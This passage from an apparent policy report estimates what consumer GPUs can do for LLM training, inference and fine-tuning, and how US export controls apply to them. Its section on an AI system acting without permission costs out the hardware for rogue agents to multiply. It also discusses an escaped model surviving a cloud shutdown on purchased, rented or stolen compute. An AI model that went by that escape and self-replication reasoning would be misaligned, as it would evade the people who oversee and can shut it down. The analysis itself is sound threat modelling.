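That fills 35 RTX 5090s or 14 H100s. The chips also have to hold intermediate results from the forward pass, so the number needed is higher. *Accelerating Large Language Model Training with 4D Parallelism and Memory Consumption Estimator* (2024) reports tests with Llama-3.1-70B on 40 GB A100s. Some ways of splitting the model ran out of memory on 128 and even 256 chips, while others ran on 128 at half the A100's peak speed.

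Engineers combine several ways of dividing the work. In data parallelism, each group of cards holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different examples. After every step, the groups average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. The amount of data they exchange grows with the size of the model.

Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different cards, like stations on an assembly line. Each card sends its results only to the next one, so little data has to travel. But the last cards wait for the first results to arrive, and the first cards run out of work before the last ones finish. With more stages, the cards wait longer:

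idle share = (stages − 1) ÷ (stages + sequences − 1)

When 10 sequences (stretches of training text) pass through a pipeline, it is idle 41 per cent of the time if it has 8 stages and 86 per cent if it has 64.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several cards, which must combine their results before the next layer can start. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) explains that engineers usually keep this splitting within one server because the cards have to communicate after every layer.

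In RTX 5090 servers, even that traffic is slow. *Puro-2B*, a paper from Tsinghua University, reports that Nvidia's driver stops gaming cards from sending data directly to each other, so the data has to pass through the host's memory. With a modified driver, the rate at which eight cards in a server combined their results rose from 14.75 to 27.34 GB/s. A similar change raised the rate for 24 cards in three servers from 8.87 to 19.93 GB/s. Nvidia doesn't support these modifications, but they show that part of the slowdown comes from software that a skilled buyer can change.

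We can use these speeds to estimate how 10,000 cards would train a 70-billion-parameter model. Suppose each copy of the model occupies 64 cards in eight servers, which gives 156 copies. The eight cards in a server split each layer between them, and the eight servers form a pipeline. The model has 80 layers that are 8,192 units wide, and every copy processes 10 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step, for a total batch of 6.4 million tokens.

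| Seconds per training step | Nvidia's driver | Modified driver | Modified driver, batch four times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at peak speed | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Combining parts of layers within servers | 3.2 | 1.7 | 6.9 |
| Waiting in the pipeline | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Averaging gradients between copies | 3.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total | 11.5 | 6.9 | 15.9 |
| Utilisation | 11% | 19% | 32% |

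So the cluster can reach 30 per cent in this model, but only with a modified driver and a large batch. Good software could do better by sending data while the cards calculate, which the table leaves out. But the table also assumes that the cards reach peak speed whenever they calculate, and that 1,250 servers exchange data as efficiently as three. The network's layout alone can make the second assumption false. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, assigning a job to randomly chosen servers can make a 512-chip cluster two to three times slower.

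A larger batch spreads the same communication over more arithmetic, but the model gets fewer updates from the same amount of text and usually ends up less accurate for the same compute.

### Measured training on gaming cards

Published measurements on gaming cards are well above 30 per cent, but they cover small clusters and mostly small models. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) presents a training program for a single machine and tests it on one and four RTX 4090s. *Puro-2B* describes the full training of a 2-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, first on 24 RTX 5090s and then on 96.

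| Cards | Parameters | Tokens per second | Reported utilisation | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 RTX 4090 | 7 billion | 4,300 | 61% | 109% |
| 4 RTX 4090s | 7 billion | 16,500 | 58% | 105% |
| 4 RTX 4090s | 14 billion | 7,800 | 54% | 99% |
| 4 RTX 4090s | 32 billion | 3,400 | 51% | 99% |
| 24 RTX 5090s | 2 billion | 487,000 | 73% | 114% |
| 96 RTX 5090s | 2 billion | 1,550,000 | 59% | 92% |

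The last column measures utilisation against the 16-bit peak, so it is the right figure for the training-compute formula, which uses the same peak. It can exceed 100 per cent because both teams did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits, which is twice as fast. Their own utilisation figures use a higher peak to allow for this. The Tsinghua team, for instance, did 72 per cent of the operations in 8 bits, so it used a blended peak of 327 TFLOP/s per card.

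Using 8-bit numbers reduced accuracy only slightly in these tests. In *Puro-2B*, training was 1.36 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and the loss in quality was equivalent to wasting about 2 per cent of the compute. Schultheis and Alistarh caution that low precision often works in short runs but fails in longer ones.

The four-card machine could train a 32-billion-parameter model because the program moved much of the training state into the host computer's ordinary memory and fetched it back when needed. Replacing Nvidia's standard communication software raised the speed for the 14-billion-parameter model from 4,300 to 7,800 tokens per second. But training the 32-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter would be impractical, because it would take six years at 3,400 tokens per second.

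The Tsinghua run finished in 17.6 days and used about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP. GPT-4's estimated total is about 1,200 times as large. The best version of the model cost $6,900 and approached the performance of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. That price covers only the cards' time in the final run, at $0.31 an hour. The team estimated this rate by spreading the cost of its hardware and electricity over five years. Some private providers confirmed similar prices, but Nvidia's licence leaves almost no public rental market for the card.

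Moving from 24 to 96 cards cut each card's speed by 19 per cent. The total batch stayed the same, so each card had a quarter as much work between exchanges. If 10,000 cards could each run as fast as the 96 did, they would do 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, three-quarters of the compute used to train GPT-4. The run gives little reason to expect this, since its model was small enough to fit on two to four cards and the team avoided tensor parallelism because the links were too slow.

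Splitting a model more finely across gaming cards can greatly slow training. *Dissecting the Runtime Performance of the Training, Fine-tuning, and Inference* (2023) compares servers with RTX 4090s and with A800s, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. In one test of fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model, the A800 server was 4.9 times as fast as the 4090 server, and 12.6 times as fast when each card stored only a slice of the weights and fetched the rest from the others. Better communication software might have narrowed the gap, as it did for Schultheis and Alistarh's machine.

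Data-centre clusters also fall well short of their peak speed. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) reports 44 to 52 per cent of peak on up to 3,072 A100s. Its estimate for a trillion-parameter model implies eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, which is consistent with the chips repeating the forward pass to save memory. Without the repetition, 52 per cent becomes 39. In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022), speed per A100 fell from 126 to 113 TFLOP/s as the cluster grew from 280 to 420 servers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports only 21 per cent for steady training on Nvidia's newer B300s. Assuming 30 per cent for 10,000 gaming cards is therefore generous for a large model.

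### Are data-centre chips three times as fast?

IAPS estimated that data-centre chips would have a threefold lead over consumer cards in training large models in 2025, growing to fivefold in 2035. It based this estimate on published research and interviews with experts in distributed computing. It expected consumer cards to be slower mainly because of their lower peak performance and memory bandwidth, so it gave less weight to the links between cards.

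The threefold estimate overstates the H100's speed advantage for small models and probably understates it for large ones. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation sustains about 396 TFLOP/s. The RTX 5090s in the Tsinghua run sustained 192 to 238 TFLOP/s each, so the H100 would be only about twice as fast. In the 70-billion-parameter example, where the RTX 5090 reaches 11 to 32 per cent of its peak, the H100 would be 6 to 17 times as fast.

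For the factor to be three, each RTX 5090 would have to sustain 132 TFLOP/s on a large model, or 63 per cent of its 16-bit peak. The buyer's cluster would then do 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, half of GPT-4's total. The estimate may come from comparing peak speeds, since the H100's peak is three times the RTX 4090's (990 ÷ 330) if the gaming card accumulates results in 16-bit precision. With the 32-bit accumulation usual in training, the H100's peak is six times as high.

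### Training over slow links

Low-communication training reduces the traffic between copies of a model. In the best-known method, DiLoCo, each group of chips starts with the same weights and trains on its own data for hundreds of steps without contacting the others. The groups then average the changes in their weights, apply the average to the shared model and start the next round from the result.

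*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models with 60 million to 400 million parameters. In the main experiment, eight groups that communicated once every 500 steps reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism with the same compute. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. Using the same compute for eight times as many small updates gave 14.72 but took eight times as long.

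Going from 8 groups to 64 used eight times as much compute but lowered the perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. A buyer with 1,250 servers would therefore gain little by treating each one as a separate group, even if the model fitted on a single server.

### Covenant-72B

The strongest evidence that the approach works for larger models is Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion parameters. Lidin and colleagues trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections, using about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, with an average of 16.9 in each round.

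The run used SparseLoCo, a relative of DiLoCo that also compresses the updates. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025) introduced the method and describes its use on models with up to 72 billion parameters. After every 30 training steps, each participant sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, rounded to 2 bits each, which cut the data sent by a factor of more than 146. Each participant stored the remainder and added it to later updates.

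The resulting model performed about as well as LLaMA-2-70B, a conventionally trained model that used almost twice as much compute. It scored higher than LLaMA-2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.1 per cent against 65.6), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense (80.6 against 84.3). The two models used different training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of slow links. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023 and is far behind the best current models.

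Lidin and colleagues report a "compute utilisation" of 94.5 per cent. This is the share of time that participants spent calculating (20 minutes of each round, with another 70 seconds spent communicating), not the share of peak speed their chips reached. Each participant processed 11.8 million tokens in those 20 minutes, which works out at about 540 TFLOP/s per chip, a little over a fifth of the peak of the B200s they used.

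The 70 seconds is also hard to reconcile with the stated download limit of 500 megabits per second. With the compression settings above, each update is about 2 GB, and downloading 19 of them at that rate would take 10 minutes. The chips would then calculate only two-thirds of the time. If the limit applied to each chip rather than to each eight-chip participant, the download would take 76 seconds, close to the reported figure.

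### Failures and mixed hardware

A large cluster also has to handle hardware failures. If each card fails once a year, one of the buyer's 10,000 cards fails about every 53 minutes, and in ordinary synchronised training a single failure can stop the whole job. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, lets groups train without waiting for each other. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready and gives more weight to updates from groups that have processed more data.

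Google's team trained models with up to 9 billion parameters this way, and they did as well on standard tests as models trained the ordinary way. The team also simulated a cluster of 150,000 chips, each failing once a year. Eight independent groups did useful work 98 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for a conventional system that can continue with fewer chips and 72 per cent for one that cannot. The buyer's cluster would have as many failures a year if each gaming card failed 15 times.

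SWARM runs the pipeline itself over slow links, which is harder. Each card sends its results to any available card that handles the next stage, so work can bypass failed or slow machines. Ryabinin and colleagues ran it for about four weeks on 400 T4s that the cloud provider could withdraw at any time. The T4 is a small data-centre card, but like a gaming card it has GDDR memory and no NVLink.

The model in that test reused the same weights in many layers, so it had only 1 billion parameters but needed as much compute as one with 13 billion. The T4s reached 92 per cent of the speed they would have had with a perfect network, but only 46 per cent with ordinary layers, which don't share weights. A mixed group of T4s and A100s was faster than either type alone.

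Larger models can suit this approach better. Doubling the width of a layer roughly quadruples the arithmetic but only doubles the data that passes to the next stage. In tests at 500 megabits per second, chips were busy 18 per cent of the time with a small model's layers and 82 per cent with layers the size of GPT-3's. With a network delay of 100 milliseconds, roughly the delay between continents, those figures fell to 3 and 60 per cent.

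### What remains unproven for gaming cards

| Run | Largest model | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SWARM | 1 billion shared parameters | 400 T4s; some tests with 56 A100s |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 112 H100s |
| SparseLoCo, earlier run | 8 billion | 15 groups of eight H200s |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | Up to 20 participants per round, each with at least eight B200s |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 9 billion | Google's Tensor Processing Units |

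All of these runs used data-centre chips, which differ from gaming cards most importantly in memory. Eight B200s have about 1,500 GB, enough to hold the whole training state of Covenant-72B, so each participant could keep the heavy traffic inside one server. A server with eight RTX 5090s has only 256 GB, so a group of gaming cards would need at least five servers for the same model, with fast links between them. DiLoCo and SparseLoCo do not reduce the traffic within such a group, and Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, consider it an open question whether similar savings are possible for tensor or pipeline parallelism.

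Host memory might make up for a card's limited memory. Schultheis and Alistarh's program needed about 54 GB of host memory to train a 7-billion-parameter model on one card, so a 70-billion-parameter model might need around 540 GB. They tested nothing above 32 billion parameters, and the speed of such a system is unknown.

Low-communication methods also don't reduce the total compute a model requires. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead because they can use the same methods on far more chips. The volunteer project Folding@home once gathered about 280,000 GPUs for scientific simulations, which gives some idea of how many people might contribute, but training a model is a very different workload.

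The cluster would appeal to the buyer mainly because it could be split up. Twenty sites with 500 cards each would match the number of groups in Covenant-72B, and each site would draw about 0.46 MW with cooling, far below what satellites can reliably identify. Each would have about five times the arithmetic speed of a participant with eight B200s. Its ability to use that speed on a 70-billion-parameter model would depend on the links between its 63 servers, and no published run has tested such links with gaming cards.

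## What consumer cards can run and fine-tune

If each weight is stored in 4 bits instead of 16, one RTX 5090 can run an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) with about 30 billion parameters, and a server with eight of the cards can run a model with 235 billion. At mid-November 2026 prices, the card costs $6,599 and the server $68,000, so a small business could afford to run models that would be far too expensive for it to train.

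### Why running a model asks less of the hardware

Cards that train a model together have to average their gradients after every step, which is about 140 GB of data for a 70-billion-parameter model. Running a model leaves the weights unchanged, so separate copies don't need to exchange data. If a model is too big for one card, its layers can be split across several cards, and this method, called pipeline parallelism, keeps the traffic between them small. A 70-billion-parameter model with layers 8,192 units wide sends 16 KB from one card to the next for each token. At 1,000 tokens a second that is about 130 megabits per second, which a fast home internet connection could carry. Delay is a bigger problem than volume, because a token has to pass through every card before the model can start on the next token.

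Each request has two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, and its arithmetic speed is the limit. In the second, decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time and rereads the weights for each token, so memory bandwidth is the limit. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) show in *Demystifying Cost-Efficiency in LLM Serving over Heterogeneous GPUs* how much the ratio of prompt to answer length varies. Requests in one set of real traffic averaged 2,455 tokens of prompt and 18 of answer, while those in another averaged 496 and 510, which suits gaming cards better.

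For a single user, bandwidth puts a ceiling on the speed of decoding:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B takes up about 14.6 GB at 4 bits, so the ceiling is 69 tokens a second on an RTX 4090, 123 on an RTX 5090 and 229 on an H100. Intelligibberish (2026), an anonymous blog, reports roughly 30 to 40 tokens a second on the RTX 4090, about half the ceiling. A chip serving many users can read each weight once and apply it to all their requests, which raises total output until the chip's arithmetic speed becomes the limit.

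### How much memory a model needs

Epoch AI adds up three parts:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + cache + overhead

The cache holds intermediate results for earlier text so the model doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. Epoch allows about 7 GB for a cache of 8,000 tokens and 2 GB for overhead. For 4-bit models, Epoch counts 0.54 bytes per parameter instead of 0.5 because the compressed format also stores scaling factors. With these assumptions, the largest model that fits has about 27 billion parameters on an RTX 4090 and 40 billion on an RTX 5090.

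The table applies these allowances to four model sizes. It deducts the overhead from each card, which leaves 30 GB, and includes one 7 GB cache. The trillion-parameter model is hypothetical.

| Model | Parameters | Cards at 16 bits | Cards at 8 bits | Cards at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.2 billion | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 16 | 9 | 5 |
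| Hypothetical large model | 1 trillion | 67 | 34 | 19 |

The buyer's 10,000 cards could hold 10,000 copies of Gemma 4 31B at 4 bits. If each copy used whole servers, the cards could hold 1,250 copies of Qwen3-235B or about 400 of the trillion-parameter model.

Epoch notes that reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens of output, which would raise the cache to about 15 GiB. By the same formula, the limit for one RTX 5090 would fall from 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. Some newer models store the cache more compactly, so they need less memory than Epoch allows.

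Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. This saves arithmetic and bandwidth but not memory, since the card must still hold every weight. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, for example, uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion weights per token. Intelligibberish reports that it runs at 100 to 120 tokens a second on an RTX 4090, about three times as fast as the smaller Qwen 3.6 27B.

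Rounding to 4 bits reduces accuracy somewhat. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Qwen3-8B scored 77.3 per cent on the knowledge test MMLU at 16 bits and 75.1 per cent in Nvidia's 4-bit format. Google's Gemma3-12B fell further, from 62.0 to 58.0 per cent. But at 4 bits, Qwen3-8B ran 1.6 times as fast on the RTX 5090 and used 41 per cent less energy per token.

### Measured speed and cost per token

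The same paper measured how fast several gaming cards run Qwen3-8B at 4 bits. The table combines those speeds with hourly costs of $0.44 for an RTX 5090 bought in mid-November 2026 and $0.21 for an RTX 5070 Ti bought on 1 September. The costs cover the card, its share of a server and a new site, electricity and staff, and assume that the card is always busy.

| | RTX 5070 Ti | RTX 5090 | Two RTX 5090s |
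|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts, 64 requests at once (tokens per second) | 2,899 | 4,678 | 4,466 |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.021 | $0.026 | $0.055 |
| 8,000-token prompts, 8 requests at once (tokens per second) | 211 | 411 | 530 |
| Cost per million tokens | $0.28 | $0.30 | $0.46 |
| Wait for the first token with 8,000-token prompts | 5.2 s | 0.45 s | 0.62 s |

A second card added little speed for long prompts and reduced it for short ones, because the test split every layer between the two cards, which then had to exchange data. Running a separate copy of the model on each card would have avoided that traffic. The RTX 5070 Ti is slightly cheaper per token but takes almost twelve times as long to produce the first token, far longer than its slower arithmetic explains. Requests were probably waiting for space in its 16 GB of memory.

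The paper's estimate that running a model at home is 40 to 200 times cheaper than using the cheapest commercial services includes only the cost of electricity. With the hardware included at November's price, the RTX 5090 costs $0.026 per million tokens, compared with $0.19 to $1.13 for those services in January 2026. That makes it 7 to 43 times cheaper, but only if the card is constantly busy. At 30 million tokens a day, which this card can produce in under two hours, the cost rises to about $0.35 per million, more than the $0.23 for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano.

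On the short-prompt workload, the buyer's 10,000 cards would generate about 4 trillion tokens a day if each kept up the measured speed.

*BOute* (Jiang, Fu and Yoneki, 2026) provides the best comparison with data-centre chips. It tested 24 RTX 5090s, rented at about $0.89 an hour each, against 8 H100s at about $2.69 each, so the two sets cost about the same. Speed was measured by the response time that 95 per cent of requests beat. With Llama 3.1 8B, the gaming cards were about 1.5 times as fast, close to their 1.6-fold lead in total memory bandwidth. With the 70-billion-parameter version, the H100s were twice as fast. At 16 bits, each copy of the larger model needs at least five RTX 5090s, which have to communicate over slow links.

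A system that mixes H100s and RTX 5090s can use the strengths of both. In another test, 12 H100s ran both the small and the large model, with a response time of 20.5 seconds. Replacing two of the H100s with six RTX 5090s, which ran only the small model, cut this to 17.1 seconds at the same cost.

Ownership costs in late 2026 give a similar ratio of gaming cards to H100s. An H100 costs roughly $1.45 to $1.75 an hour to own, calculated the same way as for the RTX 5090, so the cost of 8 H100s would cover 26 to 31 gaming cards instead of 24. This estimate uses H100 prices from 2025 or earlier. If those prices have risen since, the same money would cover even more gaming cards.

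The RTX 5090 has lost its price advantage for training but remains competitive for running models because of its bandwidth per dollar. Each figure below includes the chip's share of server and network costs.

| Hardware | Cost per chip | Dollars per GB/s of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, list price | $4,500 | $2.50 |
| RTX 5070 Ti, 1 September 2026 | $3,500 | $3.90 |
| RTX 5090, 15 November 2026 | $9,300 | $5.20 |
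| Blackwell chip in a GB200 rack | $42,000 | $5.20 |
| H100 | $40,000–50,000 | $12–15 |

Even at a high price, an RTX 5090 offers more than twice as much bandwidth per dollar as an H100. It offers no more bandwidth per dollar than a GB200 rack, whose fast links also let it serve much larger models.

Other measurements support this, but they are weaker evidence. In *Chasing Cheap Tokens*, Dborin found that four RTX 4090s produced tokens for $0.024 per million and an H100 for $0.039, at almost equal rent. The test model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and Dborin is a founder of Doubleword, which builds software for running models. The 4090s would lose this advantage if their rent rose by about 70 per cent and the H100's did not. Dborin expects that splitting a large model's layers across many cheap cards would also work for jobs that can wait, but he didn't test this.

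*Inference economics of language models* (2025) calculates that running Mixtral 8x22B on 23 H100 data-centre chips, at $2.10 an hour each, would cost $0.54 per million tokens, with every user getting 128 tokens a second. This can't be compared with the costs above because it is a modelled figure and Mixtral 8x22B is much larger than Qwen3-8B. No published test gives a cost per token for a model of Mixtral 8x22B's size on RTX 5090s.

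### How soon frontier performance fits on one card

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on one gaming card lag the best models by 6 to 12 months. It selected the best-scoring open models with up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 period, and up to 40 billion after the RTX 5090 came out. It fitted one trend line to their scores and another to the scores of frontier models, and measured the average distance between the two lines.

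| Measure | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences) | 12.4 months |

The Intelligence Index includes the two knowledge tests, so the first three rows are not independent. Epoch also warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, which would make the real delay longer than the measured one. The LM Arena figure supports this, since it is based on user preferences and shows the longest delay. On that measure, though, the small models were improving faster than frontier models, at 125 points a year compared with 80.

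In late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its research on the subject, had no newer estimate for single cards, only results for open models of any size. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Epoch AI estimated that the average delay for open models since January 2026 was four months, compared with about three months in its October 2025 estimate. In October 2026 it estimated a delay of 6 to 7 months for hacking ability. Models that fit on one card are a subset of open models, so their delay on the same measure can't be shorter. If they still trail the best open models by as much as in 2025, the single-card delay is now perhaps 7 to 13 months.

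In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) forecast that a model running on a 32 GB RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, a large open model, in roughly 18 months. This is one practitioner's guess, and it implies slower progress than Epoch's trend.

The delay also depends on companies continuing to publish weights. If the developers of the best open models stopped, the cards would have no new models to run.

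### Fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning updates every weight and needs the same 16 bytes of memory per parameter as ordinary training. Gemma 4 31B therefore needs 496 GB, or 17 cards, to fine-tune this way, although one card can run the model.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each layer. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, the correction is the product of two thin tables of numbers, one 4,096 × 16 and the other 16 × 4,096. Together they hold about 131,000 numbers, 0.8 per cent as many as the original layer. Only these need gradients and running averages. A variant called QLoRA also stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each.

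Assuming the corrections add 1 per cent to the parameters, the minimum number of 32 GB cards is:

| Model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, 16-bit weights | LoRA, 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17 | 3 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 126 | 17 | 6 |
| Hypothetical trillion-parameter model | 534 | 72 | 24 |

Long training texts take additional memory, so a real job may need a few more cards.

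Fine-tuning also takes little time. Training a 31-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens (several million words) takes about 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP. One RTX 5090 at 30 per cent utilisation would finish in around eight hours, for about $7 at the rental price in *BOute*. Full fine-tuning can be quick too if the host computer's memory holds part of the training state. Ten million tokens would take 49 minutes at the speed Schultheis and Alistarh measured for a 32-billion-parameter model on four RTX 4090s.

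Gaming cards also work for the longer rounds of extra training that turn a raw model into an assistant. *Puro-2B* did all of this training on RTX 5090s, though only for a 2-billion-parameter model.

One card can serve several fine-tuned versions of a model at once, because they share the original weights and differ only in the small corrections. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* tested three versions of Qwen3-8B on one RTX 5090, with 64 requests at a time, and measured 1,683 tokens a second. Switching between versions had almost no effect on speed.

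### What a small group could do

A group could run and fine-tune a 31-billion-parameter model on one card, or Qwen3-235B at 4 bits on an eight-card server. Renting eight RTX 5090s at $0.89 an hour each costs about $5,100 a month, while buying the server costs $68,000. Older hardware can also work. *DumpsterCluster* reports a year of serving 8- and 70-billion-parameter models to real users on second-hand V100s.

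Aarne and Petrie write that controls built into chips would also be weaker against a small group. Breaking rules on AI development would require tampering with many chips, but a few would be enough to break rules on deployment or fine-tuning, and one might be enough to steal a powerful model's weights.

Keeping the weights of powerful models away from such groups, as Aarne and Petrie hope to do, may help only for a limited time. Epoch estimates that a capability only a few companies have today could be available on a single card in about a year, if the weights of comparable models become public.

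### An AI system acting without permission

METR wrote in November 2024 that it saw no decisive barrier to rogue AI agents multiplying into the thousands or millions. The RTX 5090 went on sale two months later at $1,999, and its price has since more than tripled.

The number of cards depends on how many agents can share one. In the test with three fine-tuned versions, one RTX 5090 served 64 requests at about 26 tokens a second each, with some 2,000 tokens of text per request. An eight-card server with Qwen3-235B at 4 bits has about 113 GB left for caches, enough for 16 agents at Epoch's 7 GB each. At mid-November 2026 prices, the hardware for such a population would cost:

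| Model | 1,000 agents | 1 million agents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 16 cards, $0.14 million | 15,600 cards, $145 million |
| Qwen3-235B | 500 cards, $4.7 million | 500,000 cards, $4.7 billion |

METR's view still looks reasonable for thousands of agents. Prices above list roughly double the hardware bill, to $4.7 million, but a successful criminal business could afford that. A million agents running the larger model would need over a fifth of a year's RTX 5090 production if the card makes up 5 per cent of sales, and more than a full year's if it makes up 1 per cent. Purchases that large would be easy to notice. These numbers would be lower for models that need less cache per agent and higher for agents working on long tasks.

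An escaped frontier model would probably be larger than either example. Epoch lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 33 cards, or five servers, at 4 bits per parameter. A ten-trillion-parameter model would need about 180 cards, and the hardware for one copy would cost $1.7 million. Their size makes it somewhat harder for the newest models to spread on gaming cards, until smaller models become as capable.

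It may be a mistake to focus on purchases at all, because compute can also be rented or stolen. Eight H100s, with 640 GB of memory in total, rent for about $21.50 an hour, while buying them with a server would cost $320,000 to $400,000. A renter needs no capital, building or power supply, and gets chips that handle large models better than gaming cards do. Stolen compute costs the thief even less, and it wouldn't appear in any sales record. For running a few copies of a model, or running it for a few months, renting or stealing compute is more plausible than buying gaming cards. At the rental price in *BOute*, 1,000 agents running Qwen3-235B on RTX 5090s would cost about $320,000 a month, so each agent would have to earn $320 a month to cover its rent.

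Rented capacity is harder to find in bulk. Jiang and colleagues found that the number of A40 data-centre cards available varied over time from 3 to 16 on one rental marketplace and from 0 to 32 on another. Large cloud companies have far more chips, but they can shut the user out, as can the owners of stolen compute. Purchased cards matter most to a system that has to survive such a shutdown, and it would need only enough of them to keep one copy running. A model the size of GPT-4 would need five eight-card servers, which would cost about $350,000.

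## Do export controls cover consumer cards?

US export controls cover the RTX 5090 but not the RTX 5080 or 5070 Ti. An exporter can probably still ship an RTX 5090 to China without an ordinary licence if it notifies the US government 25 days beforehand and officials don't object. Which rules apply to a chip depends on its score on a speed formula and on whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centres.

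### How the test works

The current test comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The Bureau (BIS) is the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, and this rule tightened its first AI-chip controls of October 2022. An exporter starts by calculating the chip's total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = dense speed in trillions of operations per second × bits in each input number

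If the chip handles several number formats, the highest result counts. The RTX 5090 scores 6,704 at both 16-bit (419 × 16) and 4-bit (1,676 × 4). The RTX 4090 scores 5,285 (330.3 × 16), and an H100 scores about 15,800. The formula excludes the doubling for sparsity but does not adjust for the precision of the running totals, so GeForce cards are scored at the faster speed they reach with 16-bit totals. By this measure an RTX 5090 is worth 0.42 of an H100, twice its value for training.

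Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. For the RTX 5090 it is 6,704 ÷ 750 = 8.9. The rules also use this measure so that manufacturers can't get around the TPP limit by selling several small, efficient chips in place of one big one.

The last step has no formula, so the exporter has to use the maker's data sheet and similar documents to establish whether the product is "designed or marketed" for data centres. The table shows what each combination means for a shipment to China.

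| Score | Designed or marketed for data centres | Not designed or marketed for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of 4,800 or more | Licence | Notification |
| TPP of 1,600 to 4,800, density of 5.92 or more | Licence | Nothing |
| TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with density of 1.6 to 5.92, or TPP of 1,600 to 2,400 with density of 3.2 to 5.92 | Notification | Nothing |
| Anything lower | Nothing | Nothing |

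The rule treats a graphics card or a whole computer like the chip inside it, so mounting the chip on a different board doesn't lower its score.

| Product | TPP | Density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | Notification |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | Notification |
| RTX 5090 D (made for China) | 4,750 | 6.3 | Nothing |
| RTX 4090 D (made for China) | 4,707 | 7.7 | Nothing |
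| RTX 5080 | 3,600 | 9.5 | Nothing |
| RTX 5070 Ti | 2,810 | 7.4 | Nothing |
| L40 (data-centre card) | 2,900 | 4.8 | Notification |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | Licence |

Every gaming card in the table would need a licence if Nvidia marketed it for data centres, so the marketing test matters more than the speed limit. The test can also produce odd results, such as requiring a notification for both the RTX 4090 and the L40, even though the L40, which shares the 4090's chip design, scores little more than half as much.

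The limit applies to each chip, not to the total. Together, 23,800 RTX 5070 Tis match 10,000 RTX 5090s in training speed, but each one is below the limit.

### The exception for gaming cards

A licence exception is a standing permission that replaces an individual licence. The relevant exception here is Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes it as arriving alongside an exemption for consumer chips. The November 2024 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.8 Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* contains the conditions.

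An exporter needs a written purchase order and must file a notification at least 25 days before shipping. The notification includes the TPP, the performance density and a data sheet showing how the maker designed and marketed the product. Within those 25 days, BIS either confirms that the exporter can use the exception or requires a licence application. One notification can cover repeated shipments of the same product to the same customer, up to a stated quantity and value, which the exporter may base on estimated future sales. A single notification could therefore cover all 10,000 of the buyer's cards, with a purchase order for each shipment.

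A related exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), requires no notification. It covers shipments to a wider group of countries of concern and transfers inside China. A card that enters China after a notification can therefore change hands there without another one, so BIS learns who the first customer is but may not learn who ends up with the card.

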